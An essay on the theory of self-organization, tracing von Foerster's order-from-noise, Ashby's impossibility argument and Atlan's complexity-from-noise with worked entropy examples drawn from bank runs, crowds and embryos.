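# Self-organization, autonomy and self-transcendence: from second-order cybernetics to machine autonomy and loss of control

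## The problem: how can a system organize itself?

Self-organization is the growth of order in a system without an outside agent imposing the pattern. The physicist Heinz von Foerster took it up as a theoretical problem in 1959, and the biologists Henri Atlan and Francisco Varela reworked it in the 1970s. Around 1980, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy began to apply their answers to markets and political orders. Writers have since used these ideas in arguments about machines that surprise their builders.

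A bank run is a familiar case of many people acting together without anyone organizing them. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank with many customers in the technology sector, announced that it was selling securities and meant to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March, when the state regulator closed the bank. In Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank*, Michael Barr, who led the review, describes how customers with uninsured deposits read the announcement as a sign of distress, talk of a run surged on social media, and they withdrew their money.

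The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig had explained the mechanism long before. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (2022) explains, savers want to withdraw their money on demand, while borrowers need loans that won't be called in early. A bank serves both, so it cannot pay all its savers at once. A rumour that a bank will collapse can therefore cause the collapse. Even a depositor who thinks the rumour is false has reason to withdraw her money if she thinks the others believe it. Silicon Valley Bank was partly to blame for its fall, since it had failed its own liquidity tests and removed its hedges against rising interest rates. That weakness explains why the bank could fall, but not why so many depositors withdrew their money on the same Thursday.

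A crowd can move together without anyone guessing what the others believe. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed the people who pack a square in Pamplona each July for the opening of the San Fermín festival. Once the density passed about four people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move in orbits, each lasting about 18 seconds. No music or signal sets that period, and it is far longer than the rhythm of a person's own movements. Clockwise and anticlockwise turns were equally common, so the direction did not come from a built-in habit of walkers. When a security team split the crowd in two after the opening, each half kept oscillating, but faster, because the period depends on the width of the space that confines the people. The movement therefore arises "without external guidance", in the paper's phrase,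 but still depends on conditions outside the crowd.

In both Pamplona and California, people create a movement that then carries them along, and no single person can end it by dropping out. Where does the pattern come from, if nobody had it in mind? A biologist can ask this about a fertilized egg, whose descendant cells form a liver or a wing with no cell directing the others. An engineer can ask it about a machine that learns, because the engineer writes a rule for changing the connections in a network and finds out afterwards what the network can do.

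### Feedback, programs and the embryo

In a feedback loop, the result of an action influences the next action. A thermostat uses negative feedback: it compares the temperature of a room with a set value and switches the heating on or off to shrink the difference. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal gives the next depositor a better reason to withdraw. In the late 1940s a group of mathematicians, psychiatrists and anthropologists began to meet in New York, funded by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, to discuss such loops. They took the name of their subject, cybernetics, from a 1948 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In his collected essays, *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) recalls that they were struck by how a device with such a loop behaves as if it had a purpose. His example is a girl reaching for a light switch. Nobody could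 compute the path of her hand in advance, but it still ends at the switch.

Feedback explains how a system keeps to a goal, but not where the goal comes from. Somebody has to set the thermostat to 20 degrees. The idea of a program, a list of instructions that exists before the process it directs, has the same gap, because a program requires a programmer at a higher level. Lavallée (1992), in *Penser l'autonomie, penser la connaissance*, a history of French research on autonomy, describes the first cyberneticians as prisoners of the idea of a program. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued that self-organization was logically impossible, because it would take a program that programs itself. On Lavallée's account, the way out came from the embryologist Paul Weiss, who opposed the cyberneticians from 1948 on.

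That division of credit is probably too simple. Lavallée worked largely from the notebooks of the French group whose history he was writing, and von Foerster remembered cyberneticians asking the question themselves in the 1950s. The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch wanted to know how a nervous system becomes more reliable as it develops, even though its neurons keep firing as erratically as before.

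But the embryo was the hard case, and biologists had argued about it since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Biological Development* describes two camps. Preformationists hold that development starts from something whose form already exists in some way, while defenders of epigenesis hold that form emerges gradually from unformed material. Around 1890 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux defended a mechanical version of preformationism, in which the embryo is a mosaic of parts with fixed fates. His rival Hans Driesch found that an early embryo could still grow into a whole organism after losing some of its parts. As *Communication and the Emergence of Collective Behavior in Living Organisms* recounts, what a part became depended on its position among the others. Driesch then attributed this to an "entelechy", a vital factor outside ordinary physics, which made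 the idea of wholeness less acceptable to biologists who rejected vital forces.

Weiss, a Viennese experimenter who had first studied mechanical engineering, wanted to keep the idea of wholeness without the vital force. Nicholson (2026), in *The Organism as a System*, reconstructs Weiss's view from scattered writings. Weiss mainly distinguished aggregates from systems. Changing one part of a system changes other parts, whereas taking a coin out of a jar leaves the other coins as they were. In his lectures at Chicago, he liked to illustrate this with three pictures of a six-day-old chick embryo, which show it intact, then ground to a uniform liquid, then separated into fractions. All the substances are still in the tube, but their arrangement is lost, and a complete inventory of the substances will not restore it.

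Other experiments did the opposite, starting with separated cells and ending with wholes. *Pluripotent stem cell‐derived organoids* (Lancaster, 2024) describes how, early in the twentieth century, a biologist named Wilson separated the cells of a sea sponge and let them come together again, forming a new sponge. In 1952 Moscona completely isolated cells from embryonic chick tissue, and they re-formed tissues. Weiss and his colleague A. Cecil Taylor published their own experiments in 1960. They called internal "self-organization" "one of the most basic problems in the study of development" and complained that their contemporaries were preoccupied with signals from outside.

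Time's *Self-Organizing Cells* reported that Weiss and Taylor had put beyond doubt that cells organize themselves without any "cellular high command". The experiments count against a central commander, but each cell carries a set of genetic instructions in its nucleus, as the magazine also explained, so there could still be a program with a copy in every cell. Lancaster herself writes of an "intrinsic developmental programme" whose mechanism remains largely unclear. Weiss's answer, in Lavallée's summary, was that an organism has several levels and no level determines another. In this view, the whole and its elements determine each other, and the surroundings can influence the embryo's growth without controlling it. Everyone in this dispute accepts that genes matter, but they disagree over whether genetic instructions should still be called a program when their effect depends on what the neighbouring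 cells are doing.

Biologists today use "self-organization" in a fairly modest sense. *Self-Organization of Stem Cell Colonies and of Early Mammalian Embryos* uses it for the formation of complex tissue without specific instructive signals from other cells or tissues, given the right physical and chemical surroundings. Laboratories now use this process to grow organoids, small pieces of organ-like tissue, from stem cells. Lancaster, who developed brain organoids, reports that cells left largely alone build richer structures that vary more from batch to batch, and that cells under tight chemical direction give uniform results but lose much of the organ's form.

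### Von Foerster and the observer

Von Foerster, born in Vienna in 1911, came to these questions indirectly. He moved to the United States in 1949 and found work on electron tubes at the University of Illinois. McCulloch, who had read a theory of memory that von Foerster had published in Vienna, brought him to the Macy meetings. The members found his theory interesting but his English very poor, so they appointed him editor of their proceedings to make him learn the language. In 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois, which he ran until he retired in 1975. Ashby joined its staff, and Gordon Pask, an Englishman who built some of the first teaching machines, visited regularly. Pangaro (2003), in *The Past-Future of Cybernetics*, counts the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana among von Foerster's main collaborators and insists that all these men spent years on experiments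 before they became theorists. He says von Foerster's early papers start from a few simple axioms and reach surprising conclusions.

Second-order cybernetics, the approach for which von Foerster became best known, is the study of systems that includes the observer who describes them. He called it the cybernetics of observing systems, as opposed to the cybernetics of observed systems. The older phrase "cybernetics of cybernetics" comes from a talk that the anthropologist Margaret Mead gave around 1968. She could not be reached for a title, so von Foerster invented one. His favourite argument for the new approach was that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a theory that aims to be complete must account for its own writing.

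Von Foerster went on to call objectivity nonsense. He reasoned that if the observer's properties may not enter the description, nothing remains, since observing and describing are themselves properties of the observer. But a description can require an observer without depending on who that observer is. A thermometer needs a reader, for example, but that doesn't mean the temperature varies with who reads it. Von Foerster himself had described reality in 1959 as a frame of reference that is consistent for at least two observers. It is still true that how much order a person finds in a system depends on what that person can tell apart, and much of the later theory relies on this weaker claim.

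### Entropy, states and attractors

A state is one of the distinct conditions in which an observer can find a system. Take two depositors, each of whom either stays with the bank or leaves. The pair has four possible states. If each depositor tosses a coin, the four are equally likely, and an outsider needs two yes-or-no questions to learn which one has come about. The mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of this uncertainty is entropy, written H and counted in bits:

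H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of state i. If four states each have probability ¼, each contributes ¼ × 2 = ½, and the total is 2 bits. Unequal probabilities lower the total. Probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ give 1.75 bits, and if one state is certain, the total is 0.

If the second depositor now copies the first, either both stay or both leave. These two states each have a probability of ½, so the entropy drops from 2 bits to 1. Without any third party arranging it, the copying has created order in von Foerster's sense, a reduction of possibilities that lets someone who knows one element draw conclusions about the others.

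An observer who can see only the second depositor, however, would measure no change in entropy. That depositor is equally likely to leave or stay before and after the copying begins, so the entropy stays at 1 bit. The order lies in the relation between the two people, and an observer who cannot see both cannot detect it.

Entropy describes a system at one moment. Describing how the system changes over time requires a rule that determines each state from the one before. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, at which the system ends up when it starts anywhere nearby. Von Foerster's example is pressing the square-root key on a pocket calculator repeatedly. Starting from 16, this gives 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09, approaching 1. Starting from 0.0001, it gives 0.01, 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, also approaching 1. Both 0 and 1 are fixed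 points, because each is its own square root, but only 1 is an attractor, because starting even slightly above 0 leads away from 0 and towards 1.

Nothing at 1 pulls the numbers toward it. Von Foerster thought the word "attractor" was left over from the habit of explaining things by their purposes. He also pointed out that the stable value does not reveal the process that produced it. Repeated fourth or tenth roots also settle at 1.

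An attractor may also be a cycle, as in the 18-second orbits at Pamplona, and one system may have several attractors, as in a bank run. Suppose every depositor plans to leave if more than 30 per cent of the others plan to, and all of them revise their plans once an hour. If 20 per cent plan to leave at the start, nobody plans to an hour later, but if 40 per cent do, everybody plans to an hour later. "All stay" and "all leave" are both fixed points, and both are attractors. The 30 per cent threshold is invented, but Diamond and Dybvig's self-fulfilling rumour works in the same way, since it only has to push the share of depositors who plan to leave above the threshold.

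### Three meanings of autonomy

Autonomy, from the Greek for "self" and "law", is the word this literature uses most often and most loosely. In politics, people are autonomous when they make the laws they obey. Lavallée reports that the French researchers inherited the problem as two questions, whether a society can do without a religious foundation and whether its institutions can last when everybody sees that they might have been different. Varela gave the word a biological sense, using it for systems with operational closure, whose processes depend on and produce one another, as those of a living cell do. Engineers use it more plainly to mean that a machine acts without supervision, which they can measure by the hours that pass before somebody has to step in.

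A system can have one of these without the others. A robotic lawnmower works all afternoon with nobody watching, but it did not choose to cut grass and does not make its own blades. Nurses watch a patient in intensive care around the clock, but her cells are as autonomous in Varela's sense as the nurses' cells.

Later disputes often shift from one meaning of autonomy to another. An argument may start from a machine that runs for days unattended and conclude that the machine has aims of its own, or start from the closure of living cells and conclude that societies should govern themselves. Either step might be defensible, but it needs a reason beyond the shared word. In a talk on the cybernetics of cybernetics, von Foerster himself moves from a point about description to one about guilt. He argues that an observer who enters a system must be free to stipulate his own purpose, calls this observer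 autonomous, and a few lines later condemns people who say that they only obeyed orders. The team that prepared a French colloquium on self-organization in 1981 knew of this risk. Lavallée writes that one of its questions was where scientific discourse stops and ideological discourse begins.

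## Von Foerster and Ashby: order from random disturbance, 1959–1962

In May 1959, at a symposium on self-organizing systems in Chicago, von Foerster opened his talk with the thesis "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" He spent the rest of the talk explaining what such systems need. The version printed in 1960 introduced a way to measure order and the phrase "order from noise".

His opening argument relies on the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system never falls. An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. Entropy in this sense, which is older than Shannon's measure, rises as differences even out, as when a hot vessel and a cold one touch and end up equally warm.

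Von Foerster imagines a finite universe inside a shell that lets nothing through, with a surface separating the self-organizing system from its environment. If the system organizes itself, its entropy falls, so the entropy of the environment has to rise by at least as much. If any of the processes is irreversible, total entropy rises. Because the system then leaves the universe more disordered, von Foerster suggests that "disorganizing system" would be a more accurate name.

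Somebody might object that the state of the universe should not count against the system, so von Foerster moves the shell inward until it fits tightly around the system. The system is then isolated, and by the second law its entropy cannot fall. If entropy still falls in some region inside it, he can move the shell again to fit around that region, and so on until nothing is left to enclose.

The moving boundary is a bit of a trick, because each time von Foerster tightens the shell he also cuts off the supply of energy and is no longer discussing the same system. A refrigerator cools its contents by warming the kitchen. It would stop cooling inside a sealed box with no power, but that wouldn't show that there are no refrigerators. The argument rules out only an isolated self-organizing system, which is how von Foerster used it. He kept the term "self-organizing system" on condition that the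 system is in constant contact with an environment that has energy and order available, and "lives" at the expense of that environment. The entry *SELF-ORGANIZING SYSTEM* in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, credits him with showing that only organisms and their environments taken together organize themselves. By his own accounting, though, the two together lose order, because the environment loses more than the organism gains.

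Von Foerster then felt obliged to show that there is an environment. He imagines a businessman in a bowler hat who insists that he alone is real and everyone else is his imagination. The people the businessman imagines resemble him, so he must allow them to insist on the same thing, which makes him a figure in their imagination. A determined solipsist could reject this argument, since he doesn't have to grant anything to people he has imagined. Von Foerster himself says that the paradox disappears once we postulate a real world, but that is a decision rather than a proof. He has a better argument that the environment has some order, which is that entropy is still increasing, so there must be order left to lose.

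### A measure of order

An observer has to know where a system's boundary is to say that order grows inside it, but some systems have no skin to mark that boundary. The observer may pick a region, find no order growing there, and have to try another, as happened to researchers who tried to locate mental functions in parts of the cerebral cortex. Defining the system as whatever region is gaining order does not help much, because such regions may move, change shape and vanish, and von Foerster knew of no instrument that would find them.

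For the amount of order he took over Shannon's redundancy:

R = 1 − H/Hm

H is again the entropy, and Hm is the highest value it could have with the same set of states. R is 0 when every state is equally likely and 1 when the state is certain. A system organizes itself if R grows over time. Differentiating gives

dR/dt = (H · dHm/dt − Hm · dH/dt) / Hm²

and since Hm² is positive, R grows exactly when

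H · dHm/dt > Hm · dH/dt

If Hm stays the same, H has to fall for R to rise. This is the case most people have in mind. When the second depositor began to copy the first, H halved while Hm stayed at 2 bits, so R rose from 0 to 0.5. Von Foerster attributed such changes to an "internal demon". The demon might inflate the elements like little balloons until they no longer fit into holes of a certain size, or tie elements together so that the state of one makes the state of another more likely.

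But R can also grow while H stays the same, if Hm rises. The four states with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ have 1.75 bits of entropy out of a possible 2, so R = 1 − 1.75/2 = 0.125. If the number of possible states grows to eight while H stays at 1.75, the maximum rises to 3 bits and R rises to 1 − 1.75/3, or about 0.42. An observer is as uncertain about the system as before, but the system could now be far more disordered than it is.

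Adding elements is the simplest way to raise Hm, but von Foerster required that H not rise along with it. Otherwise, pouring sand into a bucket would seem to make the bucket a self-organizing system. To meet his requirement, each new grain would have to lie in the same order as the grains already there. He imagined an "external demon" who admits only elements that fit. He modelled it on the demon of the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, an imaginary doorkeeper who lets fast molecules through an opening one way and slow ones the other, so that a hot vessel gets hotter and a cold one colder. Maxwell's demon doesn't defeat the second law because, as von Foerster noted in *Disorder/Order* (1984), it needs a flashlight to see the molecules, and the flashlight's batteries run out.

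The external demon can add a third depositor. If she also copies the first, the three still have only two possible joint states, so H stays at 1 bit while Hm rises to 3 bits, and R rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If she tosses her own coin instead, she adds no more order than another grain of sand adds to the bucket, and H rises to 2 bits while R falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

When both demons act, order can grow even though entropy is rising. If H goes from 1.75 to 2 bits while Hm goes from 2 to 3, R rises from 0.125 to 0.33. Ashby did not accept the half of the criterion that counts a rise in Hm. In a 1961 handout, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *PRINCIPLE OF SELF-ORGANIZATION* quotes, he argued that Hm rises only if somebody redefines the system by changing the number of its states, so he would speak of organization only when H falls. His objection is fair for the example with eight states, since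 listing four more states does not change the system. It is less convincing for the third depositor, who did open an account. Still, somebody has to decide that she belongs to the system, and the value of R depends on that decision.

When a member of the audience objected that conditional probabilities would capture order better than redundancy, von Foerster agreed that his measure was only a suggestion. He also admitted a gap between the first half of his talk, which uses thermodynamic entropy, and the second, which uses Shannon's. Information theory has no counterpart to Boltzmann's constant, which ties thermodynamic entropy to energy and temperature, and he called this "a major trouble". Atlan later used the measure in the opposite way, treating a limited loss of redundancy as a gain in complexity.

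### The box of magnetic cubes

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had described two ways that orderly events can arise in *What Is Life?* In "order from disorder", vast numbers of disorderly molecules can together behave according to an exact physical law. In "order from order", an existing order, such as that of the genes, can produce more. Schrödinger thought the second was the real clue to life. Von Foerster proposed another clue, "order from noise", and illustrated it with a box of magnets.

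Suppose we take a magnetized sheet, with its north pole on one side and its south pole on the other, and cut it into small squares. We glue a square onto each face of a light cube, with either pole outward. We can make exactly ten different kinds of cube this way, not counting rotations. We then put many cubes into a box, add tiny glass pebbles so that the cubes can move about, and shake the box.

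Every cube in family I has a north pole on each face. The cubes repel each other, spread out and stay disordered, however long the shaking lasts.

In the next trial, half the cubes belong to family I and half to family II, which has one south face and five north faces. According to von Foerster, almost every cube of family II will attach its south face to a cube of family I, so that the box fills with pairs. In an appendix he calculates how much order this creates. He divides the box into cells with n cubes in each on average, where n is large. The maximum entropy is then about log₂(en) bits per cell, where e is the constant 2.718. Pairing halves the number of separate objects, which lowers the entropy by exactly one bit per cell, so

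R = 1/log₂(en)

R is about 0.21 with ten cubes per cell and about 0.09 with a thousand. Von Foerster conceded that this was not impressive.

So von Foerster moved on to family IVB, in which the three faces that meet at one corner are north and the three that meet at the opposite corner are south. Every cube can attach to others on several sides. Shaking the box produces an elaborate structure that he thought might pass for surrealist art. He said that if he hadn't given away the trick with the magnets, he would have kept a straight face and credited the structure to the shaking and some little demons in the box.

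Von Foerster almost certainly never built the cubes. He introduces them with "Assume I get myself a large sheet" and reports no numbers of cubes or shaking times. The famous picture of order from noise, a pair of before-and-after drawings by Gordon Pask, shows what von Foerster expected to happen. There is also a physical reason to doubt that anyone had tried the simpler versions. Magnetic field lines that leave a magnet have to return to it, and if every face of a cube is a north pole, they can return only through the gaps along its edges. The fields of the six squares nearly cancel, so real cubes of family I would hardly repel each other, and cubes of family II would stick to one another instead of pairing up with family I. Cubes of family IVB would attract each other as he wanted, so the mistake does not affect his principle.

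The same shaking leaves one population of cubes disordered and assembles another, so the difference must lie in the magnets. The magnets determine which contacts hold. The shaking moves the cubes from one position to another without favouring any, and without it, magnetic cubes that lie too far apart would never meet. Von Foerster likewise traced his demons to the "intrinsic structural properties" of the elements. He said that no order had gone into the box, only "cheap undirected energy".

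Von Foerster did not say how hard to shake the cubes, though the result depends on it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Order from noise* restates his principle with a landscape of valleys, in which deeper valleys stand for more stable states. Left alone, a system rolls into the nearest valley, which may be shallow. Random pushes can get it out, and because shallow valleys are easier to leave than deep ones, the system tends to end up in a deep one. If the pushes never weaken, however, it never settles. The best procedure is to start with strong noise and reduce it gradually, much as metalworkers anneal metal by cooling it slowly. A cube that has joined the structure at a bad angle has to break loose before it can settle in a better position, so too little shaking would preserve the early mistakes and too much would break up the good joints as well.

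Von Foerster made a similar point when the audience questioned him. He said that a system that freezes into one state can no longer adapt, and that the state may be the wrong one. He also gave an example from his own classes, where he made mistakes on purpose because students who corrected him remembered the point better. This is a poor example of random disturbance, since the mistakes were deliberate.

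Von Foerster ended the talk with a joke about Robert Auerbach, who was going to describe to the same meeting how separated and mixed embryonic cells reassemble into organs. He hoped that Auerbach, if he knew how the cells did it, would keep it to himself so that self-organizing systems would "remain miraculous things". The cubes look trivial only because we know about the magnets. Likewise, a person's surprise at a self-organizing system shows that they do not know the mechanism, but it is little evidence of how unusual the mechanism is.

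### Ashby's impossibility argument

Ashby was the first to use the word "self-organizing" at any length in print, in a 1947 paper, according to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) argued that no system can be self-organizing in one common sense of the word. Von Foerster co-edited the volume that included this paper.

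*More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) reports that Ashby separated two meanings of self-organization. In the first, a system's separate parts join up, as the magnetic cubes do. Ashby found this meaning "perfectly straightforward". In the second, a machine changes its own way of behaving from a bad one to a good one. Ashby wrote that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense."

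Ashby defined a machine's organization as the rule that takes each of its states to the next. A machine that reorganizes itself would have to change this rule. Suppose again that depositors have a 30 per cent threshold, but that anyone who has ever planned to leave has a threshold of 20 per cent from then on. If an observer records only the depositors' plans, the rule seems to change after the first scare, because 25 per cent planning to leave used to be followed by calm and is now followed by a run. If the observer also records each depositor's threshold, a single unchanged rule covers both periods: each depositor compares the share of others planning to leave with their own threshold, and lowers that threshold to 20 per cent if they have ever planned to leave.

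If a newspaper article lowers the thresholds instead, the depositors' rule does change, but the depositors do not change it themselves. We can count the newspaper as part of the system, but then the larger system has a fixed rule of its own, which it does not change either. Ashby concluded that a machine can only appear to organize itself, and only when it is coupled to another machine that changes it.

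Ashby's own model of an adaptive organism, the homeostat, works in this way. As Jeffrey Goldstein describes it in his introduction to a reprint of Ashby's paper, the homeostat has a few essential variables that must stay within certain limits. When a change in the surroundings pushes them outside those limits, an upper level of the machine randomly resets the lower level's connections. If the new connections bring the variables back within the limits, the machine survives with those connections; otherwise it fails. The random resetting corresponds to the shaking, and the limits correspond to the magnets.

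Shalizi objects to the impossibility argument because most people mean something else by self-organization. The objection is right and can be taken further. Ashby defines the machine's rule to include every way its behavior might change, so no change in behavior can count as a change in the rule. By the same definition, nobody has ever changed their mind, since a complete description of a person would include the rule by which their opinions change. The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows mostly from how Ashby defines the rule.

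In a looser sense, Ashby thought that self-organization happens almost everywhere. He reasoned, in passages included in Principia Cybernetica Web, that systems in general go to equilibrium and that most of a system's states are not equilibria. A system that settles down therefore selects a few states from many. Von Foerster's square-root calculator selects the number 1 in this sense. Ashby also claimed that every isolated system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments, which is much too strong. Shalizi points out that some chaotic systems wander over nearly all of their possible states and never settle.

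### How much depends on the observer

Whether the depositors' rule changed depended on what the observer wrote down. Ashby generalized this point, writing that a substantial part of the theory of organization concerns properties that are "relational between observer and thing". Gershenson and Heylighen quote the remark in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* and give the example of a system with four states, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. One observer can tell all four states apart, while others see only two groups and may group the states differently.

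| What the observer can tell apart | Entropy at first | Entropy later |
|---|---|---|
| All four states | 1.72 bits | 1.97 bits |
| a₁ or a₂ from b₁ or b₂ | 1.00 bit | 0.97 bits |
| a₁ or b₁ from a₂ or b₂ | 0.72 bits | 1.00 bit |

The same change is a loss of order for two of these observers and a slight gain for the third. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organization is a way of looking at systems, not a class of systems. In a later review, *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024), Gershenson adds that the useful question is when the description helps. He thinks it helps when somebody wants to relate individual behaviour to a pattern in the whole, and is superfluous for, say, the average height of a population.

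By 1984 von Foerster had gone further and declared that order and disorder are our inventions. His best example is the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0, which looks random until one spells out the numbers in English and sees that they are in alphabetical order. He reasoned that the order is ours because we choose the language. But we choose only the language, and once we have chosen English, the sequence is alphabetical regardless of what we decide.

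Ashby's position was more careful. In *Design for a Brain* he defined a system as a list of variables that the experimenter picks, as distinct from the real machine, which has infinitely many. He then described an experimenter who watches two independent pendulums through six dials and tries one list of variables after another. Berrisford (2019), in *Some commentary on Ashby’s cybernetics*, quotes the result that only three of the lists let the experimenter predict what comes next. The experimenter can propose any list, but whether it allows prediction depends on the pendulums. The same reply applies to Gershenson and Heylighen's table, because any two observers who group the states the same way will calculate the same entropy.

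### Has self-organization disappeared or only moved?

Neither argument rules out self-organization, which requires only that no outside agent impose the pattern. Von Foerster showed that a system growing more ordered draws energy and order from its environment, but the environment can supply both without supplying the pattern, as the shaking does. Ashby showed that the rule of a whole system stays fixed, but a fixed rule can still produce a great deal of order, as it does with the cubes.

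Ashby's demand for another machine is also weaker than it sounds, because that machine may be part of the same body. His own remedy was to enlarge the "self" to include the outside agent. Berrisford gives the example of two tennis players who interrupt a match, agree on a new rule and play on. In his view, they briefly step into a higher system. That may be right, but they are still the same two people, and nobody else told them what to do.

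The arguments do raise the question of how much of the pattern was there before the shaking. Whoever glued the magnets onto the cubes limited which structures could form. If every cube had fitted only one neighbour, like the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, that person would have fixed the final structure in advance, and the shaking would only have assembled it. Von Foerster's cubes of family IVB are all alike, so a great many structures would hold together, and chance events during the shaking determine which one forms. Self-organization in this sense comes in degrees, depending on how many structures the parts allow.

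In both models, though, somebody decided beforehand what would count as success. Von Foerster picked the magnets, and Ashby set the limits within which the homeostat's variables had to stay, but nobody does this for a chick embryo. Von Foerster mentioned mutation as a natural example of useful noise, which suggests that natural selection takes the place of the person who glued on the magnets, but he did not say how an organism comes to have its own limits to stay within.

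## Atlan's theory of complexity from noise and the dispute over chance, 1972–1990

Von Foerster measured order by redundancy and held that a system organizes itself when its redundancy rises. Henri Atlan, a French biologist born in 1931, kept this measure but argued in a 1972 book, and again in *Entre le cristal et la fumée* ("Between Crystal and Smoke") in 1979, that a living system organizes itself while its redundancy falls. According to his principle of complexity from noise, errors inside a redundant system can increase the variety seen by an observer of the whole system.

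The magnetic cubes did not satisfy Atlan because, as Simons explains in *Self-Organizing Life*, he thought that anyone who knows about the magnets should expect the structure in the box, which grows by repeating itself, much as a crystal does. This understates a little the variety of the family IVB cubes, which can join in many ways, but even they only make more of the same material. We can work out what the rest of a salt crystal looks like from one corner, but we can't learn anything about the eye from a slice of liver. Smoke is at the opposite extreme from crystals, since its shapes vary endlessly and nobody can predict them in detail. Atlan placed living things somewhere between crystals and smoke.

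### Why variety rises and then falls

Atlan measured organization by the entropy H itself. Von Foerster's definition of redundancy, R = 1 − H/Hmax, can be rearranged as

H = Hmax(1 − R)

where Hmax is the maximum entropy, von Foerster's Hm. Both factors can change over time, so by the product rule

dH/dt = (1 − R)·dHmax/dt − Hmax·dR/dt

Suppose random errors keep occurring in the system. They break up repetitions and links among its parts, so R falls and, because of the minus sign, the second term adds to H. But errors also destroy parts, which lowers Hmax, so the first term subtracts from H. In a highly redundant system, this loss is small because 1 − R is small, and there is plenty of redundancy for errors to remove. As R approaches zero, 1 − R approaches one and little redundancy remains, so the loss exceeds the gain.

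In an invented example of the effect, a system starts with a maximum entropy of 100 bits and a redundancy of 0.8, and each year errors remove 9 per cent of its remaining redundancy and 1 per cent of its maximum entropy.

| Year | Hmax (bits) | R | H (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.31 | 62 |
| 20 | 82 | 0.12 | 72 |
| 40 | 67 | 0.02 | 66 |
| 60 | 55 | 0.00 | 55 |

Variety peaks in about year 22 and then declines, although errors occur at the same rates throughout. Atlan interpreted the rise as development and the decline as ageing, both caused by the same errors. A system that starts with a redundancy of only 0.05 would decline from the first year. He therefore required a system to start with enough redundancy to serve as a reservoir. He also required it to be resilient enough that small disturbances do not destroy it at once. The anatomist Xavier Bichat had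 defined life as the set of functions that resist death. Marks (2019) reports in *Biology and complexity* that Atlan changed this to the set of functions capable of using death.

The equation follows from the definition of redundancy, so it holds for anything that has states and probabilities and is less informative about life than it looks. A new deck of cards, for example, comes in a known order, so its entropy is zero. Shuffling raises the entropy to its maximum, about 226 bits. If we keep shuffling until cards wear out and we throw them away, the entropy falls again. The deck's entropy has risen and fallen as Atlan describes, but the deck has not developed in the biological sense. An embryo differs because its new variety has a function, which H does not measure.

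Atlan came to see a similar problem in the standard theory of complexity, which ranks random sequences highest. *Projet et signification dans des réseaux d'automates* (Atlan, 1993) describes a remedy he had worked out with Moshe Koppel. The shortest description of a sequence consists of a program, which gives the structure shared by a whole class of sequences, and data, which pick out one member of the class. For example, the program "write every digit twice" turns the data 011000101 into 001111000000110011. Atlan and Koppel call the length of the program alone the "sophistication" of the sequence. A long random sequence has almost none, because its program is just "print" and everything else is data. A crystal also has little, since "repeat this unit" is a short program. Sophistication is therefore low for both crystal and smoke, which fits Atlan's picture of life much better than H does.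 However, no general procedure finds the shortest description of a sequence, so nobody can simply calculate the sophistication of an organism.

The 1972 book's place in biology is also disputed. Admirers credit Atlan with foreseeing later research on noise in cells and on the limits of the genetic program. *Henri Atlan's early writings*, a study of the book, grants that he criticized the idea of a genetic program early, but finds that his approach was at odds with molecular biology. Researchers in the United States had already given up trying to apply information theory to organisms, and the study traces Atlan's stress on the second law of thermodynamics and on the limits of Darwinism to older French traditions. Being unfashionable did not make the project wrong, but it also had a practical difficulty that Atlan did not remove. To calculate H for an organism, somebody has to list its possible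 states and give each a probability.

### What the part loses and the whole gains

Errors usually spoil a message, but Atlan argued that they can also increase complexity, depending on the observer's position. In the earlier example of the two depositors, suppose A tosses a coin and B copies her. If B never makes a mistake, the pair has an entropy of 1 bit, as before, and B receives 1 bit of information about A's choice.

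Now suppose that a bad telephone line makes B get A's choice wrong 11 per cent of the time, in either direction. Even somebody who knows what A chose is then uncertain about B, by

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.5 bits

B now receives only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits about A. An observer of the whole has 1 bit of uncertainty about A, and the same 0.5 bits of noise adds uncertainty about B, for a total of 1.5 bits.

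| How often B copies wrongly | What B receives about A | Entropy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 11 per cent of the time | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Half the time | 0 bits | 2 bits |

At an error rate of one half, B's choice is independent of A's. If B copied wrongly every time, the total would drop back to 1 bit, because B would always do the opposite of A and each choice could be worked out from the other. Noise in Atlan's argument means unpredictability, and an error that always occurs adds no unpredictability.

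This arithmetic is sound and is probably the most durable part of the theory, but it doesn't show how much noise is good for a system. In Atlan's model, as Marks summarizes it, the system works best with some transmission between A and B and some errors. The entropy of the pair, however, keeps rising as noise increases until A and B are independent and no longer form a system. To get an optimum in between, we have to add the requirement that A and B stay coordinated, and how much coordination they need can't be determined from entropy alone.

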